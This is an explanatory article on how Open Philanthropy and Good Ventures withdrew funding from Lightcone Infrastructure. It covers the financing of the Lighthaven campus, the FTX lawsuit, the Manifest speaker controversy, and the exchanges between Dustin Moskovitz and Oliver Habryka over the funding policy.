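# Open Philanthropy's withdrawal of funding from Lightcone Infrastructure, and what it meant for Lighthaven

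## How Lighthaven was bought and who paid for it

Lighthaven is a conference campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley, California. Its owner, the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, rents it out for conferences and residential programs, many of them about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Lightcone also runs the web forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that directs most of the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, used to be one of Lightcone's largest backers. In October 2023 Lightcone received an "exit grant" of $370,000, a final payment to ease the end of support for its work outside LessWrong and some exploratory projects, according to Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2023). In 2024 LessWrong also became ineligible for Open Philanthropy's support.

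By then Lightcone owed about $20 million on the campus, none of it to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the purchase either, though some of its grant money went into the renovation.

### The organizations

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI, in 2009. The team that became Lightcone rebuilt the site in 2017 and later added the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. In 2021, as its work spread beyond websites, the team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure. Its leader, Oliver Habryka, had earlier run the first EA Global, a conference for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Their movement overlaps heavily with the "rationality community" around LessWrong, and the two have often shared funders.

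Open Philanthropy investigates possible grants and recommends the ones it likes, but the money usually comes from somewhere else. In Open Philanthropy's *Governance* the organization explains that several entities award the grants, most commonly a foundation called Good Ventures, and that Tuna and Moskovitz account for most of the grantmaking. Tuna and Moskovitz founded Good Ventures in 2011 and, as Wikipedia's *Good Ventures* notes, aim to spend most or all of its money before they die. The foundation has had no full-time staff of its own. For research and recommendations Good Ventures has relied on Open Philanthropy and on the charity evaluator GiveWell. (Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.)

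A Good Ventures grant to Lightcone needed approval from both Open Philanthropy's staff, who had to think the work worth funding, and Good Ventures, which had to agree to pay. Outsiders can usually treat the two as one funder, but the difference matters when the staff who have studied an organization want to fund it and the couple whose money it is would rather not. Habryka says this was Lightcone's position after 2024.

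Two other funders were involved in the purchase. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money that comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. It appoints recommenders who propose how to divide the money, using software that Lightcone helped build. The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 amid revelations of fraud.

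### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone began expanding into physical spaces in 2021. In interviews, LessWrong users repeatedly told the team that they were short of collaborators and good in-person feedback, which new website features would not fix. That August, Lightcone opened the Lightcone Offices, a rented space in Berkeley for people working on existential risk (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and related causes.

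The Lightcone Offices cost roughly $1.4 million a year, based on figures in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace (2023). They put the rent at $70,000 a month, food and drink at about $35,000 and contractors at about $5,000, plus perhaps $75,000 a year in staff time. They estimated that 500 to 600 people used the space in all, counting guests and parties, and three organizations had their main office there.

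Lightcone first planned to move the whole operation into the hotel it was buying, the Rose Garden Inn, but dropped the plan within months of the sale. In January 2023 Pace, a member of the Lightcone team, told users that the offices would close on March 24 and that nothing equivalent would open at the inn. Habryka had thought the offices worthwhile because he assumed that the effective altruism and AI safety world was roughly on track, so helping it grow was good. He had begun to doubt this before FTX fell, and afterwards he thought growth was likely enough to do harm that he could no longer justify the effort.

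Pace's reasons were more practical. Running two sites took up the team's attention, and whoever runs an office has to supply desks and otherwise stay out of the way, which leaves little room to experiment. Pace instead wanted something like an ongoing festival of workshops, events and retreats, perhaps with a small office attached for independent researchers. Lighthaven now operates in a way fairly close to that.

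### The purchase

The team had started looking for a building to own about a year before. In March 2022 Habryka and a colleague toured a Tibetan Buddhist college that was renting out spare rooms as a coworking space. The team also considered religious schools and nearly signed an office lease, but backed out when it learned that the elevator would be out of service for the first two months. Owning a building appealed to the staff because they could change it freely, for example by nailing whiteboards along every wall or turning a block of offices into bedrooms over a few days.

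The Rose Garden Inn was a small hotel spread over several buildings near the University of California campus. *Rose Garden Inn*, the sale brochure from the broker JLL, listed 40 rooms and permission to add 17 more. The hotel was badly run down, and during the pandemic its rooms had rented for as little as $70 a night. Lightcone bought it for $16.5 million, and the sale closed on November 4, 2022.

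Tallinn lent the money. The forum question *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd* pointed out that a Singapore company of that name appeared in the county's property records, apparently as the lender, and lawyers for the FTX bankruptcy estate later identified the company as Tallinn's. The loan covered the full purchase price and a further sum for building work, which Habryka has put at $3.3 million and later at about $3.5 million, making the total $19.8 million to $20 million. Lightcone pays $1 million a year in interest, or about 5%.

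The property secures the debt. Habryka once described the part that paid for the purchase as owing Tallinn about $16 million "or-a-hotel". He has also said that the true cost of the arrangement is hard to estimate, because Tallinn had probably been earning 10% to 20% a year on other investments. If Tallinn could have made 10% elsewhere, a 5% loan of this size costs him about $1 million a year in forgone returns, roughly the same amount Lightcone pays him in interest. Habryka guessed that the benefit of moving some of Tallinn's wealth out of cryptocurrency outweighed this, but he was not at all confident of it.

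FTX's part in the purchase is disputed. In July and August 2022, the FTX Foundation wired $1 million to the title company handling the sale, as a deposit to hold the property. Both sides describe this as a loan due back once long-term financing was in place. The sale closed one week before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the money was not returned on time. The FTX estate sued in 2024 to recover about $5 million. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024) reports the estate's claim that the money had bankrolled the purchase, which Habryka flatly denied. Habryka said that the escrow company had probably held the deposit all along, that the company had been trying to return it, and that Lightcone never had any of it.

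Habryka seems to be right about the purchase price, since the estate's own complaint attributes the $16.5 million to the loan from Tallinn's company. The estate alleged more broadly that FTX's unrestricted grants to Lightcone had also helped pay for the hotel and its renovation. Its lawyers alleged this "upon information and belief", the legal phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but has not yet shown. Lightcone later settled the case.

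### The renovation

Habryka has given two figures for the building work. In a late 2024 appeal for donations, he said Lightcone had renovated the hotel for approximately $6 million. In a later comment, he put the total at $7 million to $8 million and broke it down by source. That total includes $1.2 million that Lightcone spent on buying the building next door. Without that purchase, it falls to between $5.8 million and $6.8 million, so the two figures may well describe the same work. Habryka said the cost was higher than he had expected, at around the 85th percentile of his estimates, and blamed water damage and mold.

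| Item | Amount | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the Rose Garden Inn | $16.5M | Loan from Tallinn |
| Building work, first part | $3.3M to $3.5M | The same loan |
| Building work, remainder | about $3M | Largely SFF and Open Philanthropy |
| Building next door | $1.2M | Habryka named no source; Lightcone owns it without a mortgage |

The $3 million in the third row includes Open Philanthropy's contribution, but Habryka did not say how much came from Open Philanthropy and how much from SFF. SFF gave Lightcone $1 million in 2022. If none of SFF's later money went into the building, Open Philanthropy contributed roughly $2 million or more. But SFF gave again in 2023, when Lightcone had run out of cash and had liabilities to cover, so Open Philanthropy's share may have been smaller.

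### The 2022 grants

Open Philanthropy's part of the renovation money presumably came from two grants in September 2022, two months before the sale closed. In its public description, Open Philanthropy said it had recommended $4.5 million over two years to Lightcone for general support. It gave the Lightcone Offices and LessWrong as examples of Lightcone's work and did not mention the hotel. Good Ventures published an almost identical entry for the same grants, but filed them under growing "the EA community", while Open Philanthropy filed them under growing the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks.

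General support means that the recipient decides how to spend the money. Lightcone could spend some of it on renovations, and Open Philanthropy could support Lightcone without taking a position on whether the organization should own a hotel. Because Lightcone held several unrestricted grants that year, nobody can trace a particular renovation expense to a particular grant. Habryka's breakdown is his own allocation of the pooled money.

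Habryka listed $9.5 million in grants for 2022: $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $4 million from the FTX Future Fund and $1 million from SFF. Open Philanthropy meant its share to last two years, so these figures somewhat overstate its weight in any single year. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, the two largest funders in the year Lightcone bought its campus, had both stopped funding this kind of work.

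### Why Lightcone bought when it did

In 2022 money for AI safety and community projects was easier to get than it had ever been, mainly because of FTX. Habryka says people at FTX never gave Lightcone money specifically for Lighthaven, but urged it to expand aggressively. So he planned for the campus to lose about $1 million a year, which he expected donors to cover.

Another argument for buying was that owning would cost less than renting. Lightcone had paid WeWork at a rate of about $1.2 million a year for 14,000 square feet. Habryka estimated in 2023 that the Rose Garden Inn, with 20,000 square feet indoors and a large garden, would cost about $1.15 million a year. He counted $700,000 a year for upkeep and $500,000 a year for construction. The construction figure was the $3.5 million of costs that had not raised the property's value, spread over seven years. He assumed that the property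 would gain 5% a year in value, which would roughly cancel the 5% interest on the loan.

The argument depends mostly on that last assumption. If the property does not appreciate, the interest counts in full and the annual cost comes to about $2.2 million, far more than the WeWork rent. A commenter who had recently been looking for offices in Berkeley also objected that WeWork charges a premium for short leases and services, and that an ordinary long lease on 20,000 square feet would cost between $780,000 and $900,000 a year. Habryka accepted that as a reasonable comparison, adding that his own figure included utilities and servicing. An ordinary office lease would not have included bedrooms or gardens, and by then Lightcone wanted event space more than desks.

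In his later comment, Habryka guessed that Lighthaven would have been worth doing even without FTX, but he thought nobody would have funded it in that case because there would not have been "remotely enough risk appetite". He also thought the project could easily have turned out much worse. He estimated that Lightcone was about $2.5 million worse off than if it had kept the old offices running. He added the roughly $3 million of grant money in the renovation to $1.5 million in operating losses, then subtracted the $2 million the offices would have cost over the same period.

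This figure assumes the campus is worth the $20 million that Lightcone owes on it. Habryka conceded that most buyers would want to turn it back into an ordinary hotel and might pay only about $15 million. At that price, the gap is $7.5 million. He defended the higher value by arguing that another operator could fill the venue with weddings and corporate events, but acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree.

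## How the funding ended in 2023 and 2024

Open Philanthropy cut Lightcone's funding twice within about a year. The first cut, in 2023, spared LessWrong, which was affected only by the second, after Good Ventures changed its policy in 2024. Different people seem to have made the two cuts, and the case that the funders left for reasons other than merit is much stronger for LessWrong than for Lighthaven.

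### The 2023 cut

Good Ventures lists two grants from October 2023, totaling $2.96 million over two years. LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects" received $2.59 million. The remaining $370,000, an eighth of the total, was an exit grant for "Lightcone's other work". Open Philanthropy published the same figures. Neither organization gave a reason for the exit or said what the other work was. The Lightcone Offices had closed in March, so the phrase presumably meant Lighthaven and Lightcone's tools for grantmakers. Those tools included SFF's software and Lightspeed Grants, a funding program that Habryka hoped would attract donors besides Tallinn. The exit grant would have covered a little over four months of interest on the campus loan.

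In a June 2024 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Habryka said Lightcone had last asked for funding about 14 months earlier, around April 2023. By his account, six months of delays followed, in which Open Philanthropy never asked how much money Lightcone wanted or what its plans would cost. Then it told him "out of the blue" that it would fund only LessWrong, while he was still expecting to explain the other projects. His best guess was that the staff had never really considered those projects, or had dismissed them early on. This is Habryka's recollection, but the timing fits, since six months from April is October.

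Neither funder published a payment schedule, so it is less clear how long the payments ran. A two-year period starting in October 2023 would end in October 2025, and its first year overlaps with the second year of the 2022 grants. Spread evenly, the 2023 grants come to about $1.5 million a year, compared with $2.25 million a year for the 2022 grants. The money may have run out before October 2025. In late 2024, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and no longer received money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, though he may only have meant that no new grants would come.

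The dates don't settle whether Open Philanthropy's staff made the October 2023 cut on the merits or were already responding to Good Ventures. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, the summary of a podcast interview co-hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand, gives Habryka's view that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation "around mid 2023 or early 2024", a period that includes the month of the cut.

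Other remarks by Habryka suggest that the staff's own views may have contributed to the decision. He has said that until late 2023, people at Open Philanthropy told him it would be extraordinary for the organization to reject a grant that most of its staff thought much more cost-effective than average. If that was true, most of the staff probably did not rate Lightcone's other projects that highly. He also conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave funding for the grantmaking tools to Tallinn, who already benefited from them. That concession does not cover Lighthaven, and Open Philanthropy never published an assessment of the campus.

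### What Good Ventures announced

On June 14, 2024, Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared a statement from Good Ventures on the Effective Altruism Forum. Good Ventures said it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole program and still planned to give more overall, but by default it would not take on new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees who were immediately affected, and it apologized to them.

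Good Ventures said that it had expanded too fast, and that each new cause took more of its leaders' time and energy than it had planned. It wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders felt "more bought in" on. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

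Berger also apologized for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophic risks. He said Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. The change could therefore affect grants outside the sub-causes that Good Ventures was formally leaving.

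The sums were small for Good Ventures. According to Habryka, it grants about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The LessWrong part of the 2023 award came to about $1.3 million a year, or roughly 0.2% of that amount, but a cut of this size could take away one of Lightcone's largest sources of income.

### The rule on rationality community building

Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes. Forum users asked for a list so that other donors would know where the gaps were, but no full list appeared. Moskovitz preferred not to discuss specific decisions because he expected the details to lead to more attacks.

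Some of the areas on the list became known through the people affected. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a contributor from the research group Rethink Priorities wrote that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Funding in those areas had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months, including publications on the welfare of shrimp and farmed insects. The contributor also thought, more speculatively, that the group had lost significant funding for research on digital sentience. Berger had mentioned the same subject as "digital minds", meaning the question of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. He gave it as an example of a new area that the staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund.

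The rule that excluded Lightcone became public mainly through Habryka, who described it in his late 2024 appeal for donations. He had received an email about the changes and heard more from others. By his account, Open Philanthropy could no longer get Good Ventures to pay for a project that did "almost any amount" of rationality community building, even if such work was only a fraction of what an organization did, and even if there was a strong case for funding the organization on other grounds. Habryka added that the exact boundaries were confusing and that people were still working them out, but Lightcone seemed "solidly out".

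Under a rule like this, an organization cannot become eligible by applying for money only for its AI work. Good Ventures still funded AI safety, and AI is the largest single topic on LessWrong, but by Habryka's account Open Philanthropy could not recommend grants even for the AI Alignment Forum, because Lightcone also builds up the rationality community. It could have recommended them if Good Ventures had only stopped paying for rationality meetups and workshops. Giving up Lighthaven would not have made Lightcone eligible again either, because LessWrong is the center of that community.

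Two other people have backed up parts of this account. Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, later referred to Good Ventures' decision "to exit this broad space", which confirms that Lightcone fell within one of the abandoned areas. When Habryka complained in June 2024 that the new policy was closer to a blacklist than to a shorter list of priorities, Moskovitz replied that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". Neither confirmed Habryka's claim that a small amount of community building was enough to disqualify an organization, a detail that matters a good deal to groups less central to the community than Lightcone.

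### Whether merit played a part

Habryka believes that Lightcone's funders left for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of its work, and that none had come to think less of it. Good Ventures' statement about the 2024 decision partly supports his view. But funders say this kind of thing to every grantee they drop, and its leaders wanted causes they felt "more bought in" on, which suggests that they found some of the work less convincing than the rest. Open Philanthropy's staff, who had studied Lightcone for years, provide better evidence.

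Open Philanthropy staff ran two surveys, with about 200 respondents in 2020 and about 350 in 2023. They invited only people they thought were doing some of the most promising work on global catastrophic risks, and asked which organizations, people and programs had drawn respondents into the field or made them more effective there. For the 2020 survey, the staff weighted each answer by the impact they expected from the respondent's work, then compared each organization's "impact points" with what it had spent.

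LessWrong cost $46 per point. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours cost $88, the Centre for Effective Altruism together with its forum $223, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, $273. Only SPARC did better, at $9, but volunteers do most of its work and the estimate put no price on their time. The comparison was not exhaustive. Open Philanthropy chose organizations partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Habryka left one out of the published version at its own request. (It had ranked below LessWrong.)

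For 2023, Open Philanthropy shared only how often people had picked each item among their top four, rounded to the nearest five. Habryka divided these counts by rough budgets for 2020 to early 2023:

| Project | Mentions | Estimated yearly budget | Mentions per $1M spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3M | 6.8 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6M | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | $5M | about 5 |
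| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | $6M | 3.6 |

Habryka called this an abuse of numbers and concluded only that Lightcone was competitive with the best alternatives. That seems right, because the gap between Lightcone and 80,000 Hours is so small that rounding alone could reverse it.

The surveys contain almost nothing about Lighthaven. LessWrong accounts for 40 of Lightcone's 55 mentions, excluding another 45 for Yudkowsky's own writing. The remaining 15 were for everything else Lightcone had done, and Lightcone had owned the hotel for only a few months when the period ended. Anyone at Open Philanthropy who looked at these results in 2023 could reasonably have decided to keep funding LessWrong and drop the rest. It is unknown whether anyone reasoned that way, and the surveys were only one of many things the staff considered.

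Rose, who had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, discussed the method in a comment on the late 2024 appeal. He thought the calculation was rough but broadly made sense, and that enough people had answered that the results did not depend on a few cases. His main worry was that the surveys did not really capture harm. Everyone who answered had ended up doing work that Open Philanthropy liked, so people whom LessWrong had put off or led astray would hardly appear. A critic could also accept that important discussions happen on LessWrong and still think they would go better elsewhere.

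He also pointed out that the surveys measure the average effect of past spending, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar will do. Users write most of what appears on LessWrong, and much of it might continue on a smaller budget. Rose guessed that returns fall off more steeply there than at many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten, which he called "a very made-up number". LessWrong's advantage over 80,000 Hours in 2020 was about two to one, so even a factor of three would erase it.

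Rose's overall verdict was still favorable. He thought that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been "strongly positive" for bringing people and knowledge into AI safety, and that they would probably remain so at least into the medium term. He called LessWrong the main place on the public internet for detailed discussion of AI safety research agendas, and said he increasingly saw links to it in mainstream news. He thought donors who shared Lightcone's goals and approach could reasonably count it among their best options. He added that he felt no personal debt to LessWrong and had historically felt less aligned with its culture than some of the other people praising it.

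Rose had no strong view on Lightcone's other current projects. His only comment on Lighthaven was that anyone judging its cost-effectiveness should count its revenue as well as its costs. He wrote that, because Good Ventures had left the area, Open Philanthropy "didn't reach a decision" on whether to continue funding Lightcone or how much to give. He was not sure what the staff would have decided.

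Habryka described the staff's opinion more warmly in the same appeal, writing that most of those working on AI safety and existential risk thought LessWrong very much worth funding and Lightcone's other efforts "at least promising". Both descriptions could be true, since Rose spoke for himself and Habryka was reporting private conversations. Rose's comment shows that Good Ventures ended the process before the staff had finished it, and that at least one of the people responsible thought well of LessWrong. It does not support the idea that Open Philanthropy was about to renew its grants.

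### The position since 2025

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again fund some of the work it had stopped funding. Good Ventures would now support work on digital minds and consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, the study of the large questions that shape humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a huge change, partly because it was already directing more money from other donors. It did not mention rationality community building in the announcement.

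Two months later, Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to Lightcone. He expected this to last at least through 2026.

Coefficient Giving has since become less dependent on Good Ventures. Habryka estimated in late 2024 that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, though an Open Philanthropy grantmaker disputed that figure. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it more than doubled the money it directed from other donors in 2025, to over $200 million. Those donors could pay for work that Good Ventures refuses to fund, and the same grantmaker said that some had already supported organizations that Good Ventures had left. But each donor decides independently, and as of late 2024 they were turning down most of what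 Open Philanthropy recommended.

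## Habryka's criticism and the funders' replies

Moskovitz replied to Habryka personally in the comments beneath Berger's June 2024 announcement. The two argued at length, and Moskovitz explained his reasons far more fully than Good Ventures had. Habryka returned to the subject in April 2025 in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. Open Philanthropy declined the hosts' invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. They warned listeners that the result was still one-sided and said that Habryka was unhappy about this too.

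### Reputation and other costs

Good Ventures had said that its leaders had limited time and energy. Habryka guessed this was a euphemism meaning that Moskovitz and Tuna did not think the abandoned work was valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to convince them. He also guessed that they had strong opinions about anything that might hurt their public reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that might be more of a burden to them.

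Moskovitz rejected the first guess, saying he thought all the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second "basically right", then took that back when readers treated it as an admission that the whole decision was about publicity. He said he had understood "weird" to include other kinds of drawbacks, and that "PR risk" was too narrow a way to think about them. He also said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all more limited than money.

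Some of his examples have little to do with reputation. He had long considered insect welfare but was not convinced that it deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about it to take over. He was also anxious about retribution for the couple's work in national politics, but he believed in that work enough to put up with the anxiety. His worry about digital minds was closer to what Habryka had in mind. He thought funding this research would encourage people to believe that fears about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, and that this would harm the whole movement as well as himself and Tuna.

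Habryka replied that he had not meant publicity alone either, but he thought Moskovitz was wrong to feel he had to defend everything he funded. Billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without explaining themselves, and Habryka thought they could give money away without explaining that either.

Moskovitz's experience had been different. In 2019 the couple made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but people in the city still blamed the couple for backing him. A public clarification helped only a little. Moskovitz had once suggested giving money to an independent endowment so he would not have to answer for its choices. His team told him critics would hold him responsible anyway, and he came to agree.

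By the time of the podcast, Habryka was complaining more specifically that even a good project now needed to have obviously low reputational risk, not just low risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Moskovitz's comments partly support this. He had said that he could not know every grantee, and that finding the time to evaluate Lightcone himself was "precisely the problem". But he had also said that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough, so more contact might not have saved any particular grant.

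One listener objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected the reputational explanation in 2024. Another person answered that Moskovitz had complained about particular misreadings while confirming the broad outline. Both descriptions fit what he wrote. Reputation was one of his reasons. He also lacked conviction about some of the work, which is an ordinary reason for a donor to stop giving, but Habryka's main claim on the podcast leaves this out.

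### The dispute over Manifest

Moskovitz also did not want to wake up to find somebody he loathed speaking from a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". He complained that the rationality community had come to welcome people with the most fringe opinions as long as they held at least one contrarian view that was true.

One forum user wondered whether he was thinking of Richard Hanania, a political commentator who had been a guest at Manifest, a festival just held at Lighthaven. The festival was about forecasting and prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and ran from June 7 to 9, 2024. Its hosts were Manifold, which runs a prediction market, and Manifold's charitable sister organization, Manifund.

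People argued fiercely about Manifest's speakers. An attendee wrote in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* that the organizers had picked several controversial speakers, who drew a significant number of people interested mainly in topics such as eugenics. Some were curious about "human biodiversity", a label for claims about inherited racial differences that critics call scientific racism. Forum critics argued that admitting people with racist views to a conference drives away those who refuse to share a space with them. One defender replied that Hanania was worth hearing as an effective critic of conservatives.

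In *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, an organizer who had invited about 40 of the 60 special guests took responsibility and asked people not to get angry at Lighthaven. The organizer's criteria, which did not cover speakers' other opinions, were that guests be notable, have something interesting to share, enjoy the festival and please many attendees.

Quillette (2024) ran an opinion piece defending the festival, which included a mathematics lecture, lively debate about AI and a "night market" for rare items. The piece responded to a Guardian report, which the writer called shabby and summarized as accusing Lightcone of using FTX money to buy Lighthaven for conferences that gave a platform to racists and eugenicists.

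Lightcone had not chosen the speakers, and the forum user who mentioned Hanania thought it unfair to blame rationalists for him. The user argued that Manifest was no more a rationalist event than an effective altruist one, and that LessWrong was about as edgy as the Effective Altruism Forum. Moskovitz replied that the rationalist norm of decoupling made room for fringe figures even at events that other people ran. Decoupling means judging a person's idea on its merits, apart from that person's other views or reputation. Moskovitz wrote that he could not control which norms the effective altruism community chose, but "I can control whether I fuel it."

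Habryka argued that a working platform practically always gives space to people its creators find despicable. He had found many people on LessWrong despicable himself, but thought his job was to let users form their own beliefs about them.

The 2024 festival cannot explain the exit grant, which came eight months earlier. The first Manifest took place in September 2023, a month before the grant, but Lightcone's application had already been pending for about five months. The 2024 festival does not explain that year's policy well either. It ended only five days before the announcement, and by then Good Ventures had already notified the affected grantees. The policy also covered shrimp and wild animals, which are unrelated to who speaks at Lighthaven. The dispute more likely confirmed an opinion Moskovitz already held.

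A year later, Yarrow Bouchard offered a moral explanation in a comment on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. Bouchard thought that Moskovitz considered the rationality community's conduct racist and did not want to be responsible for supporting it. In Bouchard's view, Habryka had turned a moral disagreement into one between people who care about truth and people who care about their image. Bouchard added that critics of racism sometimes bring up reputation themselves to avoid an endless argument about what racism is.

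Bouchard was an outsider and admitted to knowing little of the background. Moskovitz's own words support part of Bouchard's reading. He said that he could not separate himself from responsibility for grantees, "reputationally or otherwise", and that he wanted to get back to acting in line with his own values. His words are weaker evidence that racism in particular was his main concern, because he gave many other reasons.

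### Excluding a community

Habryka and Moskovitz came closest to agreement on what the policy was. Habryka called it a blacklist, meaning that it ruled out certain methods, associations and conclusions, even among people who shared the funders' aims. Moskovitz took this as an accusation of lying, because Good Ventures had presented the change as a narrowing of focus. Habryka said he had not meant to accuse anyone of lying, although he thought the announcement could have been clearer. Moskovitz accepted that the cuts were broad and explained why.

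He said he had first tried being more selective, but his impressions when a grant was made were too poor a guide to its results. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust the process by default. Excluding a whole area meant he did not have to make those judgments, but it also meant losing some good projects along with the ones he objected to.

Habryka thought that blacklisting an entire community was extreme, and rare even among philanthropists outside effective altruism. He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone helped reduce the risks from AI, or to evaluate it himself if he had time. He argued that a donor need not belong to the rationality community to fund it. If Moskovitz was right about the community's faults, he added, those faults would show up as a lack of impact.

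This does not really answer Moskovitz, who had accepted that the community might do more good than harm. He preferred to "leave potential value on the table" and no longer wanted to be responsible for the community "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). Open Philanthropy's survey results for LessWrong, however good, therefore do little to rebut his objection.

Moskovitz and Habryka also disagreed about what the rationalist community was asking for. Moskovitz said if rationalists wanted "carte blanche", they should look for funders who believed more sincerely in decoupling. He said contrarianism had begun to feel like a purity test, and he was "not pure enough" to follow. Habryka said he didn't want carte blanche, only to have his work judged by its effect on AI risk. He said rationalists were willing to listen to someone with a shunned opinion on another topic, but were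 very selective about whom they respected in the long run.

Habryka did not dispute Moskovitz's right to spend his money this way. The policy was more awkward for Open Philanthropy, because its staff could no longer get Good Ventures funding for some of the grants they might have rated most highly. Habryka offered to bet that a survey of the staff would show that the change was large. Berger said that the staff would face "somewhat more constraints" and would disagree about how damaging these were. But he confirmed that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy in weighing the policy's benefits and drawbacks.

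### Unpopular ideas and the donors they attract

Habryka feared that researchers would learn to avoid conclusions that might cost them their funding. He argued that AI risk was too complicated for a funder to decide in advance what people were allowed to conclude. The researchers he knew who worked on digital minds had chosen the subject because of how they expected AI to develop, and he thought their findings could affect practical decisions about keeping AI systems under control. He wanted funders to judge people by their consistency, the accuracy of their predictions and their record of finding new opportunities, not by how their conclusions affected one donor's reputation.

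Moskovitz largely accepted that there was a problem. He trusted Habryka's sense of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, and wrote that his decisions had "a chilling effect", which he had not intended and would try to reduce. Habryka offered to send him examples as he noticed them. Moskovitz's concession rests mostly on Habryka's impressions, so it is weak evidence of how far the effect spread. In October 2025, Berger announced that Good Ventures would support work on digital minds, reversing one of the decisions that had worried Habryka most.

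Habryka also predicted that talented people and donors would lose interest over time if unusual research disappeared. He argued that such research had played a major part in drawing money to important causes from Tallinn and two other cryptocurrency investors, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. His examples included decision theory, the suffering of wild animals, and the work of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center.

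Moskovitz found it hard to believe that these three would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy. But Habryka's claim was about the ideas, and it involved Open Philanthropy only because the organization had helped pay for some of them. Moskovitz also said he had watched the movement become "less and less appealing to other funders" and thought its taste for fringe ideas and people was part of the reason. He suggested that a less peculiar movement might have built a much larger coalition. He told Habryka that the episode should have taught him something about how his ideas came across, but that he seemed to have concluded instead that everyone else was wrong.

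Habryka agreed that he should learn something from failing to persuade someone as thoughtful as Moskovitz, which he called "crucial evidence" about the kind of integrity he tried to promote.

Neither Habryka nor Moskovitz had evidence about the donors who mattered most to the argument, those who had considered the movement and decided not to give. Habryka could name three people attracted by strange ideas, but Moskovitz could not easily have named the people such ideas had put off, even if there were many more of them. A forum user who worked on animal welfare gave Habryka some support, arguing that effective altruists had not invented mainstream projects such as campaigns for chickens, while newer ideas such as stunning shrimp before slaughter got funding only because the movement had once been willing to look odd. That suggests early donors to strange causes can accomplish a lot, but it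 doesn't show that the same donors have to keep funding them.

### Depending on one funder

Both men wanted a wider range of donors. Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for the lack of one, saying it had declined to fund his work on SFF and Lightspeed Grants and had discouraged him from doing that work at all.

A forum user found the complaint odd, asking why another funder should pay to help Tallinn give away large sums when he already wanted to do so. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was meant to be a product that any additional donor could use to distribute money. He had asked Open Philanthropy only for development and running costs, not for money to give away. He said he stopped working on Lightspeed in large part because of the 2023 cut.

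Habryka's evidence of active discouragement is thinner, and came mostly from chance conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them. Moskovitz did not dispute it, and said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and energy and accepted much of the responsibility. He said FTX's arrival had made him feel that other large donors were coming, and that he became preoccupied with the problem again after it collapsed.

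Habryka and the funders disagreed about what a new donor should do. Habryka advised against giving through Open Philanthropy because he expected its staff to keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation even when they were spending someone else's money. If a donor with more than about $200 million came along, he thought some of the staff should leave and set up a separate organization that could cooperate with Open Philanthropy.

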